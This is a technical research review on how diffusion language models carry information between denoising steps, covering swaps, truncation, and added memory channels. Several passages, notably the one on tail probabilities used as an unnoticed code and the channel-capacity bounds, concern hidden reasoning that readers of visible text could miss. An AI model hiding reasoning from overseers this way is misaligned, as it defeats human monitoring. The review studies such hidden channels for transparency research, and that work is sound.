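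Each position multiplies the ratio by its own factor. The acceptance rule allows the entropies of all but one of the accepted positions to total at most 0.1, so one token has nearly all the probability at almost every accepted position. If both samplers accept a position and the same token is most likely under both sets of scores, the factor is close to 1, for example 0.995 divided by 0.999. If both accept but a different token is most likely under the donor's scores, the factor is likely to be below 0.01. If only run A's sampler accepts the position, the factor is about 1 in 262,000. If only the donor's sampler accepts it, run A's canvas holds a random token there, which usually has almost no probability under the donor's scores.

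A position that both samplers reject has a factor of exactly 1, because each sampler would fill it with a uniformly random token whatever the scores were. The rows of the matrix at such positions can therefore differ by any amount without making the pair less natural.

### Why early steps are easier

Early in a run, DiffusionGemma's sampler has usually accepted few tokens, and the rest of the canvas is random. Suppose both runs have accepted the same three tokens at the same positions, with probabilities of 0.999 in run A and 0.995 in the donor. Then $R$ is about 0.99, because the other 253 positions don't affect it. Late in a run, with 250 accepted positions, $R$ is around $10^{-23}$ for a donor whose draft differs in ten words, if the donor's scores give each of run A's words a probability of 0.005. The late canvas almost determines the matrix, so there is little room for carry-over, and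 any swap that changes much is unnatural.

This suggests a way to build exact pairs for early steps. A researcher would run one step on the same prompt from many random starting canvases and pick out runs whose samplers accepted the same tokens at the same positions. The researcher could then fill the other positions with the same random tokens in every run, so that the canvases would be identical and only the matrices would differ. Each run was as likely to draw those tokens as any others, so every resulting combination of canvas and matrix could occur in ordinary use.

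Short answers complicate this comparison because their canvases may fill with accepted tokens early. When Engels and colleagues asked for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the model's first step already gave nearly 100% probability to padding, the token that marks unused space, at every position beyond 55. The finished response was 50 tokens long. Donors for such a prompt would have to end at roughly the same position, though the words before it could still differ.

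Natural pairs taken after one step could also show a small effect because their hidden states barely differ. At that point, most of what the model predicts comes from the prompt, which the runs share. The small effect would be a correct measurement of the carry-over at that step, but it would be weak evidence about the middle of a run, where the drafts have begun to diverge and the canvas doesn't yet show all the differences. Finding matching canvases there would take many more runs.

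Masked models have no random filler to match between runs. If a masked model has a learned memory, a researcher could find or construct two runs that filled in the same words in a different order, giving them the same canvas but different memories.

### Adding probability to a second choice

No published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure on a language model with a readable canvas. Engels and colleagues listed activation patching across denoising steps (replacing activations in one run with those from another) as an open problem for DiffusionGemma. An August 2026 follow-up study of the same model comes closest. In it, researchers manually edited the predictions passed between steps and observed the effect on the answer.

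The experimenters asked DiffusionGemma to pick any capital letter from A to W, write it, and then write the letter three places later. The model consistently chose its own pair, for example G and J. They stopped at an intermediate step and added probability to a different first letter, but not enough to displace the model's original choice from first rank. They then measured how the probabilities of the second letters changed, averaging over random seeds.

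Adding probability to one letter mainly raised the probability of the letter three places after it. In one case they added probability to H while G remained the most likely letter, and the model's answer one step later switched from J to K. The canvas was the same with and without the edit, so the change must have come through the carried predictions. The switch also shows that the network computed with a candidate that was not the most likely one. If G had stayed to the end, the answer "G, K" would have been wrong.

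This meets several conditions of the ideal test. The experimenters held the canvas fixed, averaged over seeds and compared the expected letter with the other possible letters. That comparison rules out a general disturbance that raises every alternative equally. The main difference from the ideal test is that a person wrote the second hidden state. A matrix row with G first and H second is plausible while the model still spreads probability over several letters, and the study found such a spread in DiffusionGemma. If nearly all the probability were already on G, the same edit would create a state that rarely occurs. The result shows that DiffusionGemma responds to information in lower-ranked candidates. Measuring how often such candidates affect an ordinary answer would require donors from real runs.

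The experimenters then added several letters at once, all below the leading choice. They counted a trial as a success only if the expected answer for every added letter rose by more than the average for the other letters. If each letter had an even chance of doing this, three added letters would all do it in one trial in eight. The model succeeded more often than chance, which suggests that it can apply the shift to several candidates in parallel.

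Shifting letters may be unusually easy to do in parallel. The follow-up study suggests that the model could place the letters around a circle and turn it. If letter number $n$ sits at the angle $\theta_n = 2\pi n/26$, moving three letters forward is a rotation, and a rotation is a linear operation. Applied to a blend, it gives

$$\mathrm{Rot}(0.6\,g + 0.4\,h) = 0.6\,\mathrm{Rot}(g) + 0.4\,\mathrm{Rot}(h) = 0.6\,j + 0.4\,k$$

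where $g$, $h$, $j$ and $k$ are the points for G, H, J and K. A mixture of first letters therefore turns into the matching mixture of answers without the model having to keep the two calculations apart. Multiplying a letter's number by three doesn't work this way. It triples the angle, and since $\cos 3\theta = 4\cos^3\theta - 3\cos\theta$, the operation involves cubes, which mix the contributions of G and H together. Taking an absolute value isn't linear either.

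The experimenters tried both operations and found no significant effect. That fits the explanation, but they did not show that DiffusionGemma uses a circle, and a model that is worse at multiplying letters could give the same result. They also had trouble finding similar parallel computation in other settings, so the evidence for hidden calculation on several candidates comes from one simple operation.

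The result is consistent with the claim by Engels and colleagues that people can read the carried vectors, since the added letters and the letters they produce both appear as ordinary tokens among the leading candidates.

### Removing a rising alternative

The follow-up study looked for a task where a lower-ranked candidate replaces a higher-ranked one without a researcher's edit, since an edit doesn't show what the model does on its own. It found one with the prompt "Please write a word-level palindrome", which asks for a sentence whose words read the same in both directions.

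For the first few steps, the canvas read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all." It then changed to "All for one and one for all." and stayed there. The experimenters summed the probability the model gave to each sentence's words at the positions where the sentences compete. The second sentence's total started near zero and rose steadily. When they removed that sentence's words from the carried distribution from a certain step onwards, it did not replace the first.

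The first sentence is not a palindrome. Read backwards, it begins "all fall leaves". The second sentence is a palindrome, so the alternative that developed without appearing on the canvas was correct, and removing it left the model with a wrong answer. In this case, the information in the carried distribution probably improved the result.

The experimenters kept the second sentence out at every later step, whereas a matched-state comparison would remove it only once. If the network could have found the sentence again from the prompt and the canvas, the continuing removal would have blocked that too. The ideal version would stop just before the change, remove the sentence's probability once, and let the run continue normally over many seeds. If the sentence came back later or less often than in runs without the removal, the difference would measure the carry-over. No difference would mean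 that the earlier distribution held nothing that mattered beyond the canvas.

The experimenters searched for a prompt with this behaviour, so the result shows that such a takeover can happen but not how common it is.

### Swaps in other kinds of model

Researchers have made fuller swaps in systems that lack a readable canvas. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model that reasons in a series of vectors instead of words before answering. It used pairs of prompts with the same final input but different intermediate results, and so different answers. The researchers replaced one prompt's activations with the other's, one position at a time, and recorded how often the answer changed at all and how often it changed to the other prompt's answer.

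| Position of the swap | Answer changed | Changed to the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the vector reasoning | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| Vector 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| Vector 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% |

By the fifth vector, the share that changed to the donor's answer had dropped to 0.5%, and by the sixth to zero. The gap between the two columns grows from about 9 points to nearly 20, so an increasing share of the changes led to neither prompt's answer. Counting only changes would have attributed those to the donor as well. The two prompts differed before the final input, so the visible text was not matched. The swapped vectors conflicted with the prompt the model had read, and early in the series the model usually gave the donor's answer.

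The image study mentioned above is closer in form because it swaps a hidden state partway through a diffusion process. Its model generates an image together with two sets of vectors, one for the whole image and one for local detail. The experimenters ran the model twice with different labels and noise, then replaced the first run's vectors with the second run's while keeping the first run's image, label and later image noise. Replacing both sets early in the run, at noise level 0.9, changed the final image by 0.577 on the study's normalised scale. The same swap later in the run, at level 0.5, changed it by 0.323. Both figures are averages over four pairs of labels and four random seeds.

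Replacing only the local vectors moved the image almost as far as replacing all of them, by 0.548 at level 0.9. The two kinds of swap produced different images, though, 0.441 apart on average, so the vectors for the whole image still mattered. Distance from the original was therefore a poor guide to what had changed. The same could happen with text, where two donors might each take 25 points from J, one in favour of K and the other in favour of L.

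The image study's figures would be hard to apply to carry-over in the strict sense, for two reasons. The swapped vectors came from a run with a different image, so the pairs were not natural. They also kept the second run's later noise, so part of the movement may come from that noise rather than from the vectors present at the moment of the swap.

ELF, a family of language models that denoise continuous vectors and turn them into words only at the end, provides evidence from text. In *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiplied ELF's self-conditioning signal by a factor between 0 and 1 and kept all other settings fixed. Repetition in the finished text rose with the factor. In one model, subtracting one direction from the signal at each step cut the share of repeated four-word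 sequences from 7.28% to 4.48%, while a grammar score stayed about the same.

Later text in ELF clearly depends on the carried signal, but the experiments changed that signal throughout a run, so the rest of the model's state diverged too. ELF also has no mid-run text to match between runs. The effect seems to have little to do with what a particular text is about, since one direction, estimated once, reduced repetition across thousands of samples. A hidden state can change the ending through a general bias like this without holding any facts or partial results.

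Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, give a rare example of a random control on the same family of models. They ran ELF with matched noise and pushed its vectors at step 16 towards the region where the decoder picks a particular token. This raised the decoder's margin, its preference for its first choice over its second, by 0.085 at the less certain positions. A push in the opposite direction lowered the margin by 0.186, while a matched random push changed it by only 0.009, with an uncertainty of 0.024. The effect therefore depended on the direction of the push.

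## Whether performance survives when the carried vectors are cut down

A full matched-state comparison needs many runs for every prompt. The truncation test that Engels and colleagues ran on DiffusionGemma takes less compute. It removes most of the information from the self-conditioning matrix. If benchmark scores stay about the same, the model can solve those problems without the removed information.

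### How the truncation works

Before the program blended the token embeddings into each row of the matrix, Engels and colleagues changed the probabilities that serve as weights, using one of two rules. The top-k rule keeps the $k$ most likely tokens at each position. The threshold rule keeps every token with a probability of at least $p$. Under both rules the kept tokens retain their original probabilities, and the discarded tokens share the rest equally. To arrange this, the program gives every discarded token the same score:

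$$c = \ln\left(\frac{\sum_{j \notin K} e^{\hat{\ell}_j}}{N - |K|}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the set of kept tokens, $N$ is the vocabulary size, and $\hat{\ell}_j$ is the score of token $j$ divided by the temperature.

Suppose the model gives "red" 60% at some position, "dark" 25%, "deep" 10%, and all other tokens together 5%. With a threshold of 0.03, three tokens survive. Each of the other 262,000 or so gets a probability of about 0.0000002, and the row becomes

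$$0.60\,e_{\text{red}} + 0.25\,e_{\text{dark}} + 0.10\,e_{\text{deep}} + 0.05\,\bar{e}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average embedding of the discarded tokens. That average hardly changes when a few tokens join or leave the kept set. The last term therefore shows how much probability fell outside the kept tokens, and almost nothing about where it fell.

The two rules differ most when the model is very sure or very unsure. If one token has 99.9% of the probability, the threshold rule keeps only that token, while the top-8 rule also keeps seven very unlikely ones. If the probability is spread over a hundred tokens at 1% each, the top-8 rule keeps eight of them. The threshold rule keeps none, so the row is the average embedding and contains no guess for that position.

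Engels, McDougall and colleagues called the second rule "top p" in their blog post about the work, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, but clarified in reply to a reader that they meant a cutoff on each token's own probability. Top-p sampling usually means keeping the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$, so a value of 0.03 would nearly always leave a single token.

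The truncation changed only the matrix, at every position after every step. The sampler still drew the canvas tokens from the full distribution.

### What the benchmarks show

The tests covered programming (LiveCodeBench and Natural2Code, which Google keeps private), competition mathematics (variants of the AMC, AIME and IMO contests) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The model could write out its reasoning before answering. Scores tended to rise as $k$ grew and as $p$ fell. Keeping eight tokens, or those with a probability above 0.03, was enough to match the untruncated model.

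These were the strictest settings that did not reduce performance. Engels and colleagues plot the scores for stricter settings but don't give the numbers. Their abstract claims "no decrease in downstream performance", which fits the two matching settings. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* uses the more cautious phrase "most performance" for the experiment as a whole. The August 2026 follow-up study, which edited the carried predictions in the letter-shift and palindrome tasks, describes the drop under top-k truncation in the original results as significant.

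A model could in principle use the tiny probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens as a code, which nobody would notice by reading the leading candidates. The matching settings are good evidence that DiffusionGemma does not depend on such a code for these benchmarks, because flattening the tail would have destroyed the code and lowered the scores.

A drop at tighter settings is harder to interpret because the perfectly flat tail is unfamiliar to the model. With only one token kept, a position where the best guess has 10% of the probability would pass on a row that is 90% average embedding. This problem affects only the settings where scores fell. At eight tokens, the model did just as well even though the input was also somewhat unfamiliar.

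Engels and colleagues mention other ways to treat the discarded tokens. One is to set their scores to minus infinity, which gives them zero probability and scales up the rest. In the example above, "red" would rise from 60% to 63%. With only one token kept, its probability would always rise to 100%, so the next step would receive a 10% guess as a certainty. Another is to give the discarded tokens scores based on how often they occur in ordinary text, which should be closer to the input the network normally receives. If the loss at small $k$ varied a lot between methods, much of it would be a side effect of the edit.

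### Repetitive loops

The follow-up study repeated the truncation and examined how the model failed. The model often got stuck repeating the same token without ever reaching an answer.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes the same failure without any truncation. A checkpoint from before the last stage of training often looped when the sampler allowed it only 48 steps. On one GPQA question, it worked out the energy levels of a quantum system, matched them to the correct option and checked the result three more times. It then filled the rest of its token budget with closing parentheses and gave no answer. Loops can also make the sampler end the canvas early, because repeated text is very predictable and its low entropy triggers the stopping rule. The last stage of training removed most of the loops, though the released model still occasionally repeats itself.

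The follow-up study therefore tried a gentler sampler.

| Setting | Default | Gentler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum denoising steps | 48 | 96 |
| Temperature range | 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Entropy budget for accepting tokens | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Each change makes the sampler slower to commit to tokens. In the earlier example with five positions, the sampler accepts four with a budget of 0.1 but only two with a budget of 0.02. The temperature also stays high for longer, because it falls over twice as many steps. If both schedules are linear, the temperature at the twelfth step would be about 0.71 with the default settings and 0.94 with the gentler ones.

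With these settings the loops largely disappeared, and the model performed well even when the matrix kept only the top token at each position. The researchers concluded that the sampler caused most of the original drop in performance. They suggested that truncation may have put the model outside its training conditions, and that the default settings gave it little chance to recover.

To tell whether the gentler sampler eliminated the loss from truncation or only reduced it, we need the untruncated model's score under that sampler. The researchers plot a score for the untruncated model but don't say in the text which sampler it used. Suppose the top-token version scores 50% with the default sampler and 72% with the gentler one, and the untruncated model scores 73% with the default. If the untruncated model also scores 73% with the gentler sampler, truncation loses one point. If it rises to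 80%, truncation loses eight points, but comparing 72% with the default-sampler score of 73% would make the loss look like one point.

The technical report gives scores at different step limits, averaged over GPQA Diamond (the hardest GPQA questions) and LiveCodeBench, with early stopping off and the temperature fixed at 1. Scores improved up to 48 steps and changed little after that, so doubling the steps would probably not raise the untruncated score much. But the follow-up study also changed the temperature and the entropy budget, and the last stage of training had specialised the model for few steps, so the gentler settings could raise or lower that score.

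Even with a matched baseline, a recovery under the gentler sampler wouldn't prove that the lost information was useless under the default one. A sampler that commits fewer tokens at a time gives the network more passes over the canvas between commitments, so the network can use the canvas for some of the coordination that would otherwise depend on the matrix. Cardei and colleagues likewise expect discarded predictions to matter most when a model takes few steps. Most users will run DiffusionGemma at its fast setting, since speed is its main attraction. The full distribution may help there by keeping the model out of loops, which would be a real use of the matrix even if it involves no hidden reasoning.

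### One token per position is still a wide channel

Truncation limits how much information the matrix can carry between denoising steps. Even at the tightest setting, which keeps one token per position, the matrix still passes on the model's best guess wherever the canvas shows a random token.

Counting the possible messages gives an upper limit on the information carried. With one token per position, the matrix has the same limit as the canvas, about 18 bits per position and 4,600 bits per step. When a position keeps $m$ tokens from a vocabulary of $N$, naming them takes $\log_2 \binom{N}{m}$ bits. The threshold rule can keep at most 33 tokens per position, because 34 tokens with at least 3% each would total more than 100%.

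| Truncation | Most tokens kept at a position | Bits to name them | Bits over 256 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1 | 18 | 4,600 |
| Top 8 | 8 | 129 | 33,000 |
| Probability of at least 0.03 | 33 | 471 | 121,000 |

The threshold rule has the highest ceiling of the three, though it usually keeps fewer tokens than the top-8 rule. It reaches that ceiling only if the model's probability is spread almost evenly across 33 candidates at every position, which would hardly ever happen with real text.

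These figures exclude the probabilities carried with the tokens. If the network could distinguish 100 levels of probability, the probabilities would add at most 6.6 bits per kept token, or about 1,700 bits over a canvas with one kept token per position. Even rough probabilities would help mark the accepted positions.

The carry-over defined earlier has its own ceiling. If the later output is the finished canvas, then

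$$I(Y; Z \mid V) \le H(Y \mid V) \le 4{,}600 \text{ bits}$$

because no hidden state can reduce the uncertainty about the text by more than there was to begin with. A matrix with one token per position is therefore large enough, in principle, to settle the entire finished text. Cutting it from 262,000 probabilities to one token makes it much easier to read, but doesn't by itself limit how far it can influence the answer.

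The real amounts must be far smaller. After an early step with three accepted tokens, the guesses at the other 253 positions could hold at most about 4,550 bits that the canvas lacks. Late in a run, with six positions still rejected, this limit falls to 108 bits. Most guesses also add little because they are predictable from the prompt and the accepted tokens. Measuring how much they add would require the matched-state comparisons described earlier, with a one-token matrix as the hidden state.

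A researcher could also blank the matrix's rows at rejected positions while keeping the accepted ones, then do the reverse. If the first edit caused nearly all the performance loss, the model would be relying on the guesses that the canvas doesn't show. If the second did, the model would be relying on the matrix mainly to tell accepted tokens from random ones.

### What an average can hide

Benchmark averages can miss information that matters only occasionally. The technical report lists DiffusionGemma's score on GPQA Diamond as 73.2%. On a 200-question test, a score near 73% has a standard error of about 3.1 points. If truncation made the model fail four questions that depended on lower-ranked candidates, the score would fall by two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

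Comparing answers question by question is more sensitive. A researcher could run each question 20 times with the full matrix and 20 times with the truncated one, then look for questions where the success rate falls sharply. Some gaps would be due to chance, so the researcher would rerun the questions that showed one, using new seeds. Engels and colleagues list as an open problem which questions the truncation fails on and what those questions look like. The palindrome task is one candidate, since the correct sentence started out as a lower-ranked alternative.

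These benchmarks are also a weak test of how much the matrix matters. The matrix resets with each canvas, so any result the model needs for longer has to appear in the text. With thinking switched on, the model writes many canvases per answer. The technical report gives an average of 5,647 tokens per GPQA Diamond question, or about 22 canvases. A model that reasons at this length in text could lose some ability to work things out between denoising steps and make up for it by writing more.

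Problems that the model must answer within a single canvas, without a written chain of thought, would be a harder test. DiffusionGemma scores lower on GPQA Diamond without thinking, at 64.6%. If the matrix supports reasoning that never reaches the text, truncation should lower accuracy more on such problems than in the thinking mode that Engels and colleagues tested.

### Removing the vector altogether

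Truncation compares a large hidden state with a small one. Measuring the hidden state's total contribution requires a version of the model with none. The simplest way to get one is to set the matrix to zero at every step, so that each step starts from the canvas alone. No published study appears to have scored DiffusionGemma this way, or with a matrix rebuilt from the current canvas.

In their study of repetition in the ELF models, Zhang and colleagues tried setting the signal to zero throughout, fading it out gradually, and cutting it to zero after a chosen fraction of the steps. They generated 1,024 texts for each setting from the same seed. *PreDiff-LM* reports that removing self-conditioning raised the perplexity of text generated without a prompt by 32.1 points.

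Zeros are a fairer replacement than a random vector because self-conditioned models often receive them in training. The two-pass training described earlier usually covers only some of the examples, and the rest get zeros. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) cites three papers in which models receive predictions half the time and one in which they do a quarter of the time. The DiffusionGemma team's fine-tuning toolkit uses zeros for half the examples, and NVIDIA's training code for the model can zero the input for individual examples.

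DiffusionGemma's last training stage used complete runs of its own sampler, where the matrix is zero only at the first step, when the canvas is entirely random. The released model may therefore be less well trained on half-finished canvases with a zero matrix than the fine-tuning recipe suggests.

A useful experiment would compare the model with its normal matrix, with a matrix of zeros, and with a matrix rebuilt at each step from the current canvas, as described earlier. The rebuilt matrix should use the previous step's temperature, because the normal matrix does.

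| Score with zeros | Score with a rebuilt matrix | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as normal | Same as normal | These tasks don't need the matrix |
| Lower | Same as normal | The matrix helps by giving the network a second round of computation |
| Lower | Lower | The matrix carries something the canvas lacks, or the model copes badly with the replacements |

The researcher should also record the number of steps, because the zero version might need more steps to reach the same answers, and the scores would not reflect this. The rebuilt version runs the network twice per step, so the researcher would need to compare it at equal computation as well as at equal steps.

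Retraining would help separate the two explanations in the last row, because it lets the model adapt to having no matrix. One of the technical report's Sudoku tests offers a setting for this that needs little compute. The released model solved none of the puzzles. Light fine-tuning, which changed about 8 million parameters and ran on two graphics processors, raised this to 84.4% and cut the average number of steps from 40.7 to 10.7. A researcher could fine-tune one copy with the usual recipe and another with the matrix always set to zero, then compare them on the same puzzles.

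Sudoku is a good test for this question because the whole answer fits on one canvas and the prompt forbids written explanations. Each digit also constrains many others, so guesses at undecided positions should be useful. The report's held-out set has 4,096 puzzles, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points at 84% accuracy, small enough to show a difference that a 200-question benchmark would miss.

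## What masked models gain when they are given a memory

Truncating DiffusionGemma's matrix removes information from a model that already passes vectors between steps. Researchers working on masked models have done the opposite. They take a model that passes on only tokens and masks, add a channel for more information, and check whether its scores rise. Higher scores suggest that the model could use information the tokens didn't carry. This evidence is indirect, because the channel also brings new parameters and extra training, either of which could raise scores regardless of what the channel carries.

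### MetaState

Xia and colleagues built MetaState to fix the Information Island issue. It adds a memory to LLaDA and Dream without changing their own weights. The memory has 64 slots, each a vector of 1,024 numbers, and stays the same size however long the text is. Three small networks connect it to the model:

1. Before each step except the first, the Injector adds a correction to the embeddings of the canvas tokens. Each position uses attention to pick out what it needs from the 64 slots.
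2. The original model runs as usual on the corrected embeddings.
3. The Mixer lets each slot attend to the model's final-layer activations and gather new content from them.
4. The Updater decides how much of the old memory to overwrite with the new content.

The Updater's rule is

$$s_{t-1} = (1 - z_t) \odot s_t + z_t \odot \tilde{s}_t$$

where $s_t$ is the memory that entered the step, $\tilde{s}_t$ is the proposed replacement, and $\odot$ means that the multiplication applies to each number separately. The gate $z_t$ holds a value between 0 and 1 for every number in the memory. A gate that stayed at 0.1 would leave about 35% of an old value after ten steps, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. A gate near zero would keep the value almost intact.

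The added networks have about 51 million parameters on LLaDA, or 0.6% of the model. Xia and colleagues trained them on 50,000 examples from Tülu-3, an instruction-following dataset. For each example, they run the model once on a fully masked answer to fill the memory, then on four successive canvases, revealing some of the correct tokens at random positions between them. The error signal runs back through all four steps, and blocking it between steps lowered the average score by 1.5 points.

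MetaState raised scores by an average of 4.5 points over four math and programming benchmarks. Base models, which have had only pre-training, gained 6.2 points, while instruct models, which are also trained to follow instructions, gained 2.9. On GSM8K, the base version of LLaDA rose from 67.4% to 77.9%, and the instruct version rose by one point. When Xia and colleagues repeated the instruct test with several random seeds, the gain was 0.8 points, slightly less than the variation between seeds.

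These models write an answer in blocks, and the gain from memory depends on the block size. With blocks of 16 tokens, memory raised the GSM8K score of the instruct version of Dream by 0.6 points. With blocks of 128, the plain model fell to 52.0%, while the model with memory scored 74.8%. This fits the Information Island argument, since a memory should help more when more positions are undecided at once. But with blocks of 256, both versions scored only about 50%.

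Xia and colleagues also repeated their test of answers that appear during a run and later vanish. With the memory, the share of problems LLaDA finally answered correctly rose from 63% to 66%, while the share on which a correct answer appeared at some step stayed at 79%. The memory therefore seems to have helped LLaDA keep correct answers it would have found anyway. Since the percentages are round, the test set probably had about 100 problems, which would make the improvement about three problems.

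One of the paper's printed examples points to a different mechanism, in which MetaState changes which positions Dream fills first. A shopper compares boots with two pairs of heels. One pair costs $33, the other costs twice as much, and together they cost five dollars less than the boots, so the boots cost $104. A fifth of the way through the run, plain Dream had already written "13" and a mask in the place of the final answer, and it ended with $137. The version with memory began by writing an explanation and reached $104. The example is weaker evidence that MetaState preserved a partial result, because plain Dream made its mistake so early that there was little earlier work for a memory to preserve.

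### Feeding back predictions or activations

Other researchers have added simpler channels that carry forward what the model has just computed. Cardei and colleagues feed the model's predictions back to it as extra input. Their method, self-conditioned masked diffusion, fine-tunes a trained masked model with a two-pass scheme like PreDiff-LM's. The first pass receives zeros as its extra input, and only the second pass's output counts towards the training error. The method adds no passes during generation.

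On a model trained on web text, the method cut generative perplexity, a measure of how hard the generated text is for a separate language model to predict, from 42.89 to 23.72. It also improved generated images, molecules and genetic sequences. A large fall in perplexity is weaker evidence of better text than it looks, because repetitive text is easy to predict. In the ELF models, a stronger self-conditioning signal produced more repetition.

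Cardei and colleagues found that a pretrained model adapts better if it always receives the predictions during fine-tuning, instead of getting zeros on some examples as is usual. This makes it hard to test the model by replacing the predictions with zeros. Fine-tuning never corrects the network's output on zeros, so a poor score with zeros could simply mean that the network has become worse at handling them.

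Zhong and colleagues pass the model's final-layer activations from each denoising step to the next. After the first layer's usual attention, each position attends to these activations. The model multiplies the result by a fixed scale and adds it to the position's own activations. Training uses two consecutive steps and blocks the error signal between them. The added parts increase LLaDA's size by 0.8%.

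The final layer was chosen partly because its activations change little from one step to the next. On ten GSM8K problems, the average cosine similarity between consecutive steps (how closely the activation vectors point in the same direction) stayed between about 0.96 and 0.99. This similarity makes the old activations a safe input but limits what they can add, since the next step will compute something similar anyway.

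*Learned Relay Representations*, a post from the IESL laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes a similar method called Relay. A small network transforms each position's final activations and adds them to the token embeddings at the next step. Unlike Zhong and colleagues, the laboratory backpropagates the error from each step to the one before, which trains the model to produce activations that are useful at later steps.

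The laboratory fine-tuned Fast-dLLM v2, a masked model with 1.5 billion parameters, on programming and mathematics. The table shows its scores on two programming benchmarks and the average number of passes through the network per answer.

| Version | HumanEval | Passes | MBPP | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.4% | 178.1 | 46.8% | 133.0 |
| Fine-tuned without Relay | 38.4% | 130.7 | 43.9% | 84.8 |
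| Relay, error signal blocked | 38.4% | 104.4 | 43.1% | 80.1 |
| Relay | 42.1% | 88.3 | 46.6% | 78.8 |

Relay's clearest benefit is speed. On MBPP it scored about the same as the original model with 41% fewer passes, though ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of that reduction. The 3.7-point gain on HumanEval amounts to six more problems solved out of 164.

### Gains from training alone

The models get the new channels and the fine-tuning data at the same time, so a fair baseline needs the same data without the channels. Zhong and colleagues trained this baseline version of LLaDA on the same 1,000 difficult questions for the same number of steps. They compared the versions on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target.

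| Model | Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned only | With carried activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base | Countdown | 11.7% | 14.8% | 21.9% |
| LLaDA base | GSM8K | 64.8% | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| LLaDA base | SVAMP | 80.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| LLaDA instruct | Countdown | 21.5% | 25.4% | 29.3% |
| LLaDA instruct | GSM8K | 78.6% | 83.2% | 83.5% |
| LLaDA instruct | SVAMP | 86.7% | 88.7% | 89.0% |

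For the instruct model on GSM8K, fine-tuning alone produced 4.6 of the 4.9 points gained. On SVAMP, it produced most of the gain for both models. Carrying activations between steps added much more on Countdown, where the model has to search among combinations, and for the base model on GSM8K. The Countdown percentages are consistent with a test set of 256 problems. If that is the size, the lead over fine-tuning alone is about two standard errors for the base model and one for the instruct model, treating the runs as independent.

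Zhong and colleagues also chose the best of four scales for the carried signal separately for each setting, while the fine-tuned baseline has no scale to tune. With the scale fixed at 0.5, the Countdown and GSM8K figures in the table do not change, but the instruct model's SVAMP score falls to 88.7%, the same as with fine-tuning alone.

Xia and colleagues ran a similar check for MetaState. They fine-tuned the instruct models on the same 50,000 examples with LoRA, a method that adjusts a model through small added matrices. On Dream, MetaState beat LoRA by 2.1 points on GSM8K and 4.3 on HumanEval. On LLaDA, it led by 0.3 and 0.6 points, or about four problems out of 1,319 and one out of 164. They did not run LoRA on the base models, where MetaState made its largest gains, even though base models have the most to learn from instruction data. MetaState also cut the base version of Dream from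 156 passes per answer to 79 at one setting. Some of that reduction may come from fine-tuning itself, which reduced the passes of Fast-dLLM v2 without Relay.

Relay's training method could also improve a model, even if the model carries nothing between steps. Ordinary fine-tuning hides tokens at random, whereas Relay's training follows the model's own choices about which positions to fill next, so the model trains on the kind of half-finished texts it will meet in use. UMass IESL tested this effect on difficult Sudoku puzzles with a network of about seven million parameters. Training on realistic sequences of steps with no channel already improved accuracy for a given number of passes. Adding the channel with the error signal blocked improved it further, and allowing the signal through improved it again.

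The last comparison most closely isolates the effect of training the channel. On 2,000 puzzles, at the same confidence threshold, the fully trained version finished with no repeated digit in any row, column or box 74.8% of the time, against 70.7% with the signal blocked. It also filled more cells per pass. Both versions have a channel and train on the model's own sequences, so the difference is hard to attribute to added parameters or familiar inputs.

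These Sudoku results are good evidence that the channel itself helps, but it may help mainly by saving repeated computation, as could any memory added to a masked model. Rebuilding the memory from the current canvas at each step, as suggested earlier for DiffusionGemma's matrix, would test this.

### Emptying and swapping the memory

At every step, Xia and colleagues set the memory from the previous step to zero. This deletes the memory's contents but leaves its networks in place, so the parameters stay constant. The table gives averages over their four benchmarks for the instruct models.

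| Model | Without MetaState | With MetaState | Memory set to zero at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 56.7% | 59.9% | 59.3% |
| LLaDA | 44.6% | 47.3% | 35.9% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that LLaDA depends heavily on the memory, whereas Dream keeps its computation more consistent from step to step without it. Their measurements do not support the claim about Dream. Without the memory, the similarity between consecutive steps is almost the same in both models, at about 0.975 for Dream and 0.977 for LLaDA.

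On Dream, about 80% of the gain remained when the memory was empty, probably because the Injector also reads the embeddings of the current canvas and has its own attention. It can still compute a useful correction from the visible tokens, as any small added network could. The test also left open a second channel, a vector that MetaState passes forward and the Injector uses to adjust its calculations. This vector combines the step number with an average of the model's activations. Xia and colleagues removed it in a separate run, with the memory still working, but report no run with both removed. The Dream result therefore doesn't show how much the model gains from carried information in total.

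LLaDA's collapse is also hard to interpret because Xia and colleagues don't make clear whether they retrained the networks for the run with an empty memory. In that run, its score fell nearly nine points below the plain model's, so the added networks did harm. If they only emptied the memory at test time, the unfamiliar input could explain the damage. In ordinary use the Injector never receives an empty memory, because the memory starts from learned values and the Injector skips the first step. If they retrained, it's surprising that the networks did not learn to do nothing, since the Injector starts out adding almost nothing.

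The two models also give opposite results on the two controls. LLaDA did much worse without its memory, but with it was only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. Dream clearly beat fine-tuning but did almost as well without the memory's contents.

Swapping memories between prompts would make a better control than zeros, because another prompt's memory has a normal size and structure. Xia and colleagues report no such swap. One could be run on MetaState as follows:

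1. Run the model on many prompts and save the memory and the vector of averaged activations after every step.
2. Run each prompt again, replacing both at every step with those saved from another prompt at the same step.
3. Compare the scores with those from ordinary runs and from the plain model.

If Dream still scored about 59% with memories from other prompts, the gain would come from the added networks and their training. If it fell to 57%, the gain would depend on information specific to the prompt. A fall well below 57% would be less informative, since a memory about shoe prices could cause errors in a problem about a train timetable. Separating the effects of missing and misleading information would then require a matched-state comparison.

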